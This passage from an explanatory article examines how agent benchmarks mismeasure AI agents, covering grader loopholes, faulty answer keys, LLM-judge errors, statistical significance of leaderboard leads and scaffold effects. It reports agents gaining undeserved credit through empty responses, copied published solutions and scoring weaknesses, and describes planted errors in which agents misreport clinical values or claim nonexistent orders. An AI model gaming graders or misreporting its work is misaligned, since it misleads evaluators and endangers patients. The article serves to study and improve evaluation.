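The effect on scores varied widely. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its automatic tests didn't cover enough cases. In WebArena, a web-browsing test, faulty text matching inflated scores by 5.2%. These benchmarks cover programming and browsing, so the errors may differ in size in law or medicine, but benchmarks in those fields use similar kinds of graders.

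The checklist can also help builders fix a test. When Zhu and colleagues used it to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' success by 33 points.

### Passing without doing the work

The best-known finding concerns τ-bench, where some airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

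Its successor, τ²-bench, still has this problem. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders automatically, identifies 24 airline tasks on which doing nothing gets the same grade as a correct run. By contrast, doing nothing failed on all 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science that the paper tested this way. Tasks that require a refusal are worth including, since real agents have to refuse some requests, but the grader should also check that the agent looked up the booking and explained the decision.

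In medicine, an agent can give the right answer because it failed to find the record. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), from Oracle Health AI, study this in *PatientFlowSynth*. Their agent searches simulated patient charts to assess claims, such as that a patient received a vaccine at the most recent completed visit. It must label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking sufficient evidence. If the chart doesn't contain the evidence, an agent that never finds the visit may still correctly label the claim as lacking sufficient evidence.

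The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna a hint about how the charts mark a completed visit. With the hint, the agent found the visit in all 900 cases where the correct label was "insufficient evidence", up from 661 without it. But it chose the correct label in only 29.3% of those 900 cases, down from 49.2%. Its accuracy barely changed in the cases where it found the visit both with and without the hint, so many of its earlier correct labels probably resulted from failed searches.

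A grader that checked only the labels in these cases would have scored the better search as worse. Cuturrufo and colleagues also grade the search and the records the agent cites. On their strictest measure, which requires the labels, search and cited records all to be right, the hint raised success across the whole test from 40.7% to 51.3%.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The airline tasks in τ-bench also failed agents that had acted correctly. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) audited the benchmark and found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer with a delayed flight did not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after the agent does one of those, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The audit also found errors in the shop tasks. One answer key required exchanging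 an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. Cuadron and colleagues have released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified.

In a separate audit of the 50 airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25. Nine had answers that broke the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agreed on 41 tasks, which is good agreement, but careful reviewers still disagreed on nearly one task in five.

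When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 flawed tasks, exactly half of the total, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the removed tasks must therefore have been about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), which means that agents almost never passed a flawed task five times in a row.

The 40.0% may still be wrong. The automated part of the audit examined only failed runs, so it was unlikely to find tasks that a bad answer could pass. The researchers also treated very low success rates as a possible sign of flaws, so they were more likely to remove tasks that lowered scores than tasks that raised them.

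Wrong answer keys also distort measured calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on every task and gets 90% right. If wrong keys make it fail 24 of the 50 tasks, its measured success rate is 46.8% (0.9 × 26 ÷ 50), and it looks badly overconfident.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy rose across the board when they left out the 24 flawed tasks from the Amazon audit. Among their reliability measures, calibration improved most clearly. Agents' consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong answer key can fail an agent the same way every time. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists accuracies from 32.1% to 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks. If the flawed tasks had always failed a correct agent, that agent could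 have scored at most 52% on the original 50.

### How small judging errors add up

Professional benchmarks often use an LLM judge because code can't grade a memo. Vidgen and colleagues tested the original APEX-Agents judge by comparing it with human experts, who graded answers from three models without seeing the judge's verdicts. The comparison covered 60 tasks, 20 from each profession, and produced 747 labels:

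| Experts' verdict | Judge agreed | Judge disagreed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 208 | 4 | 1.9% false failures |
| Criterion not met | 528 | 7 | 1.3% false passes |

The judge was right 98.5% of the time, which sounds more than good enough. But an agent passes a task only if the judge marks every criterion as met, so a fully correct answer has several chances to fail. If errors are independent and a task has n criteria, the chance that a correct answer fails is:

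1 − (1 − 0.019)^n

In APEX-Agents, the judge wrongly fails a correct answer roughly 7% of the time on a task with four criteria, which is about the average, and about 17% of the time on a task with ten, the most any task has. False passes have much less effect. An answer that misses one of four criteria passes only if the judge makes a mistake on that criterion and none on the other three, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

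Under these assumptions, even a perfect agent would score only about 93% on four-criterion tasks. The loss is larger for better agents. An agent that truly completed 24% of such tasks would lose about 1.8 points to false failures, whereas one that completed 80% would lose about 6. A judge accurate enough for the low scores in January could therefore lower scores noticeably once agents improved. These error rates apply only to the original benchmark, because version 1.1 has a new judge.

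The 7% is a rough estimate because it depends on just four false failures. The true rate per criterion could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. Fewer correct answers would fail if errors occur together, for instance when the judge misreads a table that several criteria refer to.

Another test by Vidgen and colleagues suggests that the way an answer is written also affects its grade. The judge made no errors when it graded the experts' own reference answers to all 480 tasks, whereas a false-failure rate of 1.9% would have produced about 37. It seems to do best when an answer resembles the one the rubric's author had in mind, so agents that give correct answers in an unusual form may lose points.

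The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the top-ranked agent, so it may have favored its own answers. It wrongly passed one of the 84 criteria the researchers examined to test for this, which is in line with its error rate for the other models. One error is too few to rule out a small bias.

A bad rubric can also produce wrong grades, even when the judge is accurate. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who were new to the tasks complete 96 of them from scratch. About 10% of those tasks had a minor problem in the prompt, rubric or supporting information, and the team then fixed such problems throughout the benchmark.

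### Unsafe orders that judges miss

The APEX-Agents judge doesn't see the steps an agent took. In medicine this could be dangerous, because a doctor who orders potassium without checking the patient's level may write the same order as one who checked. In November 2026 Ghafouri (2026) tested whether judges notice such mistakes, in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*

Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks, some by agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies of them, each with one planted error. Six open-weight models then judged the copies and the originals separately. Comparing each copy with its original shows whether a judge noticed the error or just flagged many runs.

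When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged up to 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw the full record, including what the record server had returned, they flagged 84% of the faulty runs and only 6% of the correct ones. Detection still varied widely by type of error:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught by MedAgentBench's grader | Caught by the judges, on average |
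|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| Decision that contradicts a lab result | 60 | 100% | 78% |
| Order without the required lab check | 38 | 0% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 49% |
| Claim to have placed an order that doesn't exist | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 95% |

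The benchmark's own grader missed every skipped lab check because it doesn't test whether the agent checked the labs before acting. It caught all the other errors, but it had reference answers, which wouldn't exist for a new patient.

The judges missed about half of the misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe. In nine, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to flag the run. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching these errors, perhaps because they found its explanation convincing.

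Training a judge on medicine didn't help either. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, including the general-purpose version of the same model, missed none.

Combining fixed rules with a majority vote of the judges worked best, catching 97% of the planted errors without using the reference answers. The rules checked each step and caught every skipped lab check but none of the wrong codes, which the judges were good at spotting.

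These detection rates may not hold in a hospital. The tasks are short, the errors are artificial, and no clinician reviewed the ratings of how harmful each error would be. Stronger judges might do better than these six, but false alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment, where most runs were faulty. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 100 contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. Staff who dealt with three false alarms for every real one might start to ignore the warnings.

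### Shortcuts to a high score

Even when a grader correctly accepts a result, the agent may have reached it through a shortcut that doesn't require the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, mostly in programming, research and computer use, for such shortcuts. They counted a run only if there was evidence that the benchmark had made a shortcut available and that the result had earned undeserved credit. In most of the counted runs the agent had used the shortcut, but the count also includes runs where the grader credited an invalid result.

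AutoLab, whose tasks include optimisation problems, had one of the worst results. The audit found misleading credit in 24 of the 36 runs it examined. In one, the agent got full marks for submitting a published solution, with no sign in the record that it had searched for a solution itself. In other runs, agents exploited information that should have been hidden, patterns in how the tasks were generated, or weaknesses in the scoring.

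Many of these actions would be reasonable at work. A good employee looks up a known solution before trying to invent one, and in Legal Research Bench the task is to find published law. Looking up an answer makes a score misleading only if the benchmark is presented as measuring whether the agent can work out the answer itself.

The audit found no shortcuts in five sets of runs, and for some other benchmarks it examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so its rates don't describe agent benchmarks in general. It also relied on an LLM judge. In a check against 53 runs that people had labelled, the judge found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two legitimate runs, so it probably missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported.

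In five cases where Shao, Chen and colleagues could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference came from an empty submission that had received full marks.

If an agent ignores a shortcut, its own result may be fair, but the benchmark is still flawed because a stronger agent might find the shortcut and score higher without being any better at the intended task. Shao, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, surrounding software or scoring change. This matters for APEX-Agents because Mercor published the original tasks with their rubrics and reference answers. Anyone running those tasks with web access would need to check that the agent hadn't found the answers online.

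### Checking the grader

Readers of any published score should ask how the builders validated the grader, who did the checking, and how many cases came from the field in question. For APEX-Agents, human experts checked the judge on 20 legal tasks, and the company behind the benchmark organised the comparison. That is much better than no validation, but it is weak evidence for any one kind of legal work. Overall agreement isn't enough either, because a judge can be right 98.5% of the time and still mark a noticeable share of correct answers as wrong.

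If the grader is public, a few simple tests can reveal serious flaws. The reference answer should pass, while an empty answer and a reference answer with one important mistake added should both fail. To create the mistake, a hospital could change a dose, and an accounting firm could move an expense to the wrong month. Reading some of the passing runs is also useful, since most audits start with the failures.

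A company that plans to use an LLM judge on its own work can have a professional grade about 30 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include correct answers in unusual formats and wrong answers that look convincing. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on these 30, its true error rate could be nearly 10%, so the professional should keep checking a few of its verdicts after the agent is in use.

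## How many tasks, runs and scaffolds a comparison needs

Even when the grader makes no mistakes, a score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark contains. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43 of the 75 tasks in HealthAgentBench, or 57.3%. On another 75 tasks of the same kinds, it might have passed 39 or 47. To judge whether a lead is real, a reader first needs to know how much scores vary in this way.

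### The margin of error on one score

Suppose an agent passes a randomly chosen task with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A pass is then 1 − p away from the average result, and a failure is p away. The average squared distance, known as the variance, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the number of passes in n tasks has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

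standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An agent that passes 43 of 75 tasks has a measured pass rate of 57%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the margin of error is about 11 points and the plausible range runs from 46% to 68%. Liu and colleagues show similar ranges in their chart of the HealthAgentBench results. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

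### The smallest lead a test can detect

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43 tasks, five more than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed 38 each. The margins of error around the separate scores are a poor guide to whether this lead is real, because all three agents took the same tasks and a hard set would have lowered all three scores. A paired test, which compares two agents using only the tasks that one passed and the other failed, is more precise.

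If two agents are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, use this to work out the smallest lead that could ever count as statistically significant, meaning that equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result less than 5% of the time. The best case for the leader is that it wins every disagreement. With m disagreements, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction is:

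2 × (1/2)^m

Suppose two agents each run once per task, and one agent wins every task on which their results differ. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 6.25% for five such tasks, which is above the usual 5% threshold, and 3.1% for six. So with one run per task, the test can't detect a lead of fewer than six tasks, or 6/n of a benchmark with n tasks.

| Tasks | Example | Margin of error on a score near 50% | Smallest detectable lead |
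|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | τ-bench, airline | ±13.9 points | 12 points |
| 75 | HealthAgentBench | ±11.3 points | 8 points |
| 100 | PhysicianBench | ±9.8 points | 6 points |
| 480 | APEX-Agents, original version | ±4.5 points | 1.25 points |

Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra on HealthAgentBench is five tasks, or 6.7 points, which is too small to be statistically significant whichever tasks each agent passed. The results by category show that Opus 5.5 passed at least eight tasks that Astra failed and Astra passed at least three that Opus 5.5 failed, which makes the lead look weaker still. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to three about 23% of the time.

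When two real agents are compared, each nearly always solves some tasks that the other fails, so the lead needed is usually well above the minimum. If they disagree on 20 tasks, the leader has to solve 15 of them, a lead of ten tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a collection of agent runs from Princeton University. On the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the true gap between two agents would have to be 30.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On a programming benchmark with 307 tasks, 6.6 points would be enough.

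A rough formula gives the number of tasks needed for the same 80% chance. If D is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree and d is the true gap between them, then:

n ≈ 7.84 × D / d²

If two agents disagree on a quarter of the tasks, detecting a 20-point gap between them takes about 50 tasks, a 10-point gap about 200, and a 5-point gap about 800. Few benchmarks in medicine, law, finance or operations have 800 tasks, so most are large enough to distinguish good agents from mediocre ones but too small to rank the top two.

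Two agents may differ in quality even when the gap between their scores isn't statistically significant. In results Srinivasan and Menzies took from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small programming benchmark, the top agent cost $170.78 to run on 48 tasks. Another agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference wasn't significant. With only 48 tasks, we can't tell whether the cheaper agent is nearly as good or much worse. The result does justify testing it further before paying five times as much. A similar choice arises with HealthAgentBench, where one attempt at all 75 tasks cost about $354 with Opus 5.5 and $136 with Sonnet 5.5.

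### Tasks that share a project or a template

The standard error formula assumes the tasks are independent, but benchmark builders often write many tasks around the same material. An agent that misreads the main spreadsheet in an APEX-Agents project may fail several tasks in that project. One that misunderstands the potassium dosing rule in MedAgentBench may get the dose wrong for many patients. These repeated failures add little new information.

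Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each group contains m tasks, and r is the correlation between results within a group, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

An r of 0 means two tasks in a group are no more alike than any other two, and an r of 1 means an agent passes or fails the whole group together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

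The original APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in 33 projects, or about 14.5 per project, and MedAgentBench has 300 tasks from ten templates, or 30 per template. The values of r in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the correlation could matter:

| Assumed r | APEX-Agents: equivalent independent tasks | MedAgentBench: equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 286 | 122 |
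| 0.1 | 204 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 31 |

If results on tasks in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on a 24% score in APEX-Agents grows from 3.8 to 5.9 percentage points. MedAgentBench loses more precision because its groups are larger. Its correlation is probably higher too, since tasks from the same template differ mainly in which patient they involve.

In the MedAgentBench scores from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was about seven tasks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, just above the minimum of six. But if all seven tasks came from the same template, the lead would show only that Opus 4.8 handles one kind of order better.

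In HealthAgentBench, for example, all six clinical calculation tasks draw on the same 51 questions. Opus 5.5 passed all six and GPT-6 Astra passed two, which accounts for four of the five tasks by which Opus 5.5 leads overall. Without this category, Opus 5.5 leads by 37 passes to 36.

When two agents take the same tasks, r should be the correlation between the differences in their results on tasks from the same project. It may be lower than the correlation between the results themselves, because a confusing project tends to hurt both agents. With task-level results, resampling whole projects avoids the need to guess r. This means drawing 33 projects at random, allowing repeats, calculating the gap between the agents, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of those gaps gives the margin of error. The method works less well for MedAgentBench, which has only ten templates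 to draw from.

### More runs or more tasks

Running each task several times reduces the luck within a task, such as an unlucky choice of search term early in an attempt. It does nothing about the luck of which tasks the builders chose. If an agent runs each of n tasks k times, then:

standard error = √((B + W/k) / n)

B measures how much the agent's true success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. They add up to p(1 − p), the variance from the first formula. More runs per task reduce only W's contribution to the variance of the estimate. If an agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, W is zero, so extra runs don't help.

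Suppose an agent has a pass rate of 50%, and B and W are equal:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | ±7.4 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±6.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | ±3.5 points |

In this example, doubling the number of tasks helps as much as running the original tasks an unlimited number of times. Extra runs may still be the better choice, because a new legal research question can take an attorney four hours to write, while another run costs a few dollars. Estimating pass^k also requires extra runs.

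The 6/n rule assumes one run per task, so repeated runs can make leads smaller than 6/n detectable. APEX-Agents had eight runs per task in January, but the one-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 still wasn't significant.

Sometimes the tasks in a test are the only ones that matter. A company might want an agent for the same 40 reports each month and test it on all of them. The choice of tasks then adds no chance error to the result, and the company needs more runs, not more tasks.

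### The same model in another scaffold

Finding out whether one model's lead over another depends on the scaffold requires testing the same models with different scaffolds. More tasks or runs with a single scaffold won't show this. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on two of the workplace benchmarks. In one version, the agent had only specialised tools, such as functions for reading a spreadsheet or sending a message. In another, it had only Bash, a command line where it could write and run its own code.

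| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate with specialised tools | Pass rate with Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (480 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.2% | 30.0% |
| APEX-Agents (480 tasks) | GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| TheAgentCompany (174 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.1% | 50.6% |
| TheAgentCompany (174 tasks) | GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 47.7% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored within three points of each other whenever they had the same tools. But on TheAgentCompany, a comparison of Opus 4.8 using Bash with GPT-5.5 using specialised tools would show a 25-point gap, which a reader might attribute to the models rather than the tools.

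The size of the effect on TheAgentCompany may be partly due to the tools. That benchmark has no specialised tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues built 60, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. APEX-Agents came with its own application tools, so its smaller gap of 5 to 6 points is probably a better guide to the effect of changing the scaffold in professional work. Even that gap is larger than many of the leads on its leaderboard.

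In those tests the scaffold moved both models in the same direction, but it can also change which model scores higher. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, first gave agents only the tools for the benchmark they were taking, then the combined tools of seven benchmarks. On 50 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 60% to 49% with the smaller set of tools but trailed it by 32% to 48% with the larger one. These models are now old, and GPT-5 stayed slightly ahead on average across all seven benchmarks, but the result still matters to a company that plans to connect an agent to all of its software at once.

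### Ranking systems and ranking models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimates how stable a ranking would be if the tasks or scaffold changed. It analyses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from the Harbor Index collection. Its measure ranges from 0, when the order is all noise, to 1, when the order would stay the same. The paper calls this "reliability", but "ranking stability" is a clearer name because it does not measure how dependably an agent works.

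On the nine HAL benchmarks, ranking stability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold. For the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing scientific results | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
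| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Results for systems and models differ so much because a system includes its scaffold. If a model does well only in one scaffold, that is a real strength of the system and a buyer can pay for it, but it is noise to someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

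The formula for models shows why more tasks help so little. With t tasks and s scaffolds:

ranking stability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, S is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, t, grows, the terms containing t shrink toward zero, but S/s stays the same because it depends on the number of scaffolds, s. Unlimited tasks would therefore add at most 0.097, which is the gain on the τ-bench airline tasks. By the same formula, doubling the number of scaffolds for those tasks would raise the upper limit from 0.669 to about 0.80.

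The figures for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models. On Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151, but the plausible range ran from almost 0 to 0.577. The finding that models are harder to rank than systems is much more certain than any single estimate.

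A ranking can also be stable when the scores behind it are not. If a new scaffold lowered every model's score by 15 points, the order would stay the same, but fewer agents could pass a rule such as "use any agent above 70%". Hardy and colleagues found that scores were consistently less stable than rankings, and that on several benchmarks the stability of the scores was close to zero.

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks ranks models on varied work more reliably than taking them all from one. Hardy and colleagues project that ranking stability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking,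 but the top model was the same only 83% of the time.

Most of these benchmarks test programming, science, web browsing or general assistance. Only the airline tasks clearly belong to one of the four fields, so the exact figures may not hold for law or medicine. A stable ranking pooled across benchmarks is also of little use to a specialist buyer, such as a law firm, if none of the benchmarks test the kind of work it does.

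### Top tens without an order

A ranking can be highly stable even when tests can't distinguish neighbouring agents. Hardy and colleagues reported a ranking stability of 0.944 for complete systems on the τ-bench airline tasks, yet Srinivasan and Menzies, using HAL data for the same tasks, found no significant difference in 79.8% of the pairs they compared. Srinivasan and Menzies used a strict test, and the two methods aren't directly comparable, but much of the contrast arises because one measures the stability of the whole ranking and the other measures differences between pairs. A ranking that includes very weak agents can keep roughly the same order even if the agents at the top are indistinguishable.

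In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared the top agents on each of three leaderboards: SWE-bench Verified (software repair), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and OSWorld-Verified (desktop computer use). They sorted the agents into tiers by going down each list from the leader and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the first agent in the current one. Because this takes many comparisons, they adjusted the test to keep the chance of any false split at about 5%.

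The top ten agents formed a single tier on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, the seven agents with usable data formed two tiers. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers, but two years later they spanned 3.6 points. The statistical test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. The typical top agent still failed more than a fifth of the tasks, so scores were not close to the maximum.

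Grading errors make the order even less certain. Other researchers had written stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. That share varied by about 2 points between agents, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the errors reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been tied. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of neighbours is noise.

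### Scores that go beyond pass or fail

Dong and colleagues think many benchmarks stop separating agents because they reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query but records only whether the time is below a limit, so a query that just meets the limit gets the same credit as one that runs ten times faster.

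To test how much information is lost when measurements are reduced to pass or fail, one study ran four models three times each on 13 tasks and kept the measurements. Pass rates didn't distinguish Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about speeding up a financial portfolio calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus 5 typically made it 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference solution. These results are good evidence about particular tasks, but with so few runs they are weak evidence about which model is best overall.

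They propose a graded score that compares the agent's result, J, with a weak baseline and a strong reference solution:

score = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and an attempt that fails the basic check gets 0. If the reference solution makes a query four times as fast as the baseline, an agent that doubles the baseline speed scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes the query 16 times as fast scores 2.

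Raising the pass mark is a simpler way to separate the top models, but it makes weaker models harder to tell apart. Dong and colleagues tried it on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When a pass meant matching the median human contestant, the top ten models formed one tier. When it meant matching the contest winner, the newest models split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. The graded score separated the newest top ten into three tiers, and no model scored zero on every task.

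Graded scores don't always help. On MLE-bench, where pass or fail already separated the leaders well, the graded score did slightly worse. Many professional tasks also have no suitable quantity to measure. A refund is either correct or not, and no measurement shows that one legal memo is three times as good as another. Dong and colleagues found no such quantity in a sample of 20 τ²-bench tasks, and they say that rubric-graded work, as in GDPval, also lacks one.

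The prediction tasks in HealthAgentBench are an exception. They already measure how accurately the agent's model ranks patients by risk, so a graded score would be easy to add. For memos and accounts, the closest equivalent is partial credit, but it has the weakness seen with the law firm's accounts in APEX-Accounting.

### Checking a lead

The first step is to divide 100 by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives a quick upper estimate of the margin of error in percentage points, about 11.5 for 75 tasks and 4.6 for 480. If the tasks come in groups, such as several from the same project or template, the true margin is larger, and the number of groups may be a better guide than the number of tasks.

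The next step is to convert the lead into a number of tasks. With one run per task, a lead of five or fewer tasks counts as a tie. Judging a larger lead requires counting the tasks each agent solved that the other failed. This count requires task-level results, so a reader should be cautious if the benchmark doesn't publish them.

The agents can then be grouped into tiers. On HealthAgentBench, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 share the first tier. GPT-6-sol is 12 tasks behind the leader. It belongs in a lower tier only if there were no more than 30 tasks that one of the two agents passed and the other failed, and the published category results don't show whether that was the case. GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5, which are 17 and 19 tasks behind, are significantly worse than the leader in direct comparisons. Price, speed and performance in the relevant category are better reasons than rank for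 choosing between agents in the same tier.

A company's own trial has the same limits. With 40 past cases and one run each, it can't detect a lead smaller than 15 points, so it is better to compare two or three finalists than ten candidates. Each finalist should run with the same scaffold and all the tools it will have at work, because the company is buying that combination.

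## What a success rate says about reliability

An agent that clearly outperforms other agents can still fail a task it completed correctly on an earlier run. Pass@1 doesn't show this because it averages over both tasks and runs. Results from repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative, and both APEX-Agents and PhysicianBench report them.

### Always, sometimes and never

In the January results from APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash had the best pass@1 (24.0%) and the best pass^8 (13.4%), which is the share of tasks on which all eight attempts passed. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 46.3% and a pass^3 of 28.0%.

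These pass^k figures are well below pass@1, but they would be far lower still if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent. Flash would then have about a 0.001% chance of passing a task eight times in a row (0.24^8), and GPT-5.5 would have about a 10% chance of passing three times in a row (0.463^3). Flash would also pass at least once in eight attempts on 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.76^8), but Vidgen and colleagues found that it did so on only 36.7%.

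The real figures differ so much because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are almost impossible:

| Agent | Benchmark | Runs per task | Passed every run | Passed some runs | Passed no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | APEX-Agents | 8 | 13.4% | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | APEX-Agents | 8 | 11.0% | 29.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | APEX-Agents | 8 | 8.8% | 25.2% | 66.0% |
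| Gemini 3 Pro | APEX-Agents | 8 | 6.5% | 30.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | PhysicianBench | 3 | 28% | 34% | 38% |

The last row combines the three averages that Liu and colleagues publish. Their pass@3 of 57.4% is lower than the 62% in the row, apparently because their calculation gives less than full credit to tasks with only one or two passes.

The tasks in the "some runs" column cause users the most trouble because the result of any one attempt is hard to predict. Flash passed about 45% of its runs on them. A single success is weak evidence that Flash can do a task reliably, because 44% of its passing runs were on tasks it also failed at least once. The other 56% were on tasks it passed every time (13.4 ÷ 24.0).

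Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ in how consistently they pass the same task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 18.4%, but Opus 4.5 passed all eight runs (pass^8) on about 42 of the 480 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on about 31. The order of the agents changes little as k increases, though GPT-5 was just behind Gemini 3 Pro on pass@1 and ahead of it on pass^8 (7.7% to 6.5%). Vidgen and colleagues say the order stays the same and conclude from this that agents differ little in consistency.

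Pass^3 and pass^8 aren't comparable, because every extra run is another chance to fail. With more runs, GPT-5.5 would probably have failed at least once on some of the 28 PhysicianBench tasks it always passed.

### Four parts of reliability

Repeated runs measure only one part of what people mean by a reliable colleague. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge whether a system is safe to depend on, and found four recurring concerns:

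- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence tells the user when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

They measure consistency of outcomes by running each task several times and taking the share of runs that passed, p. With T tasks, the score is:

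outcome consistency = (1/T) × the sum over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes exactly half the time. Here is an agent that attempts four tasks five times each:

| Task | Runs passed | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
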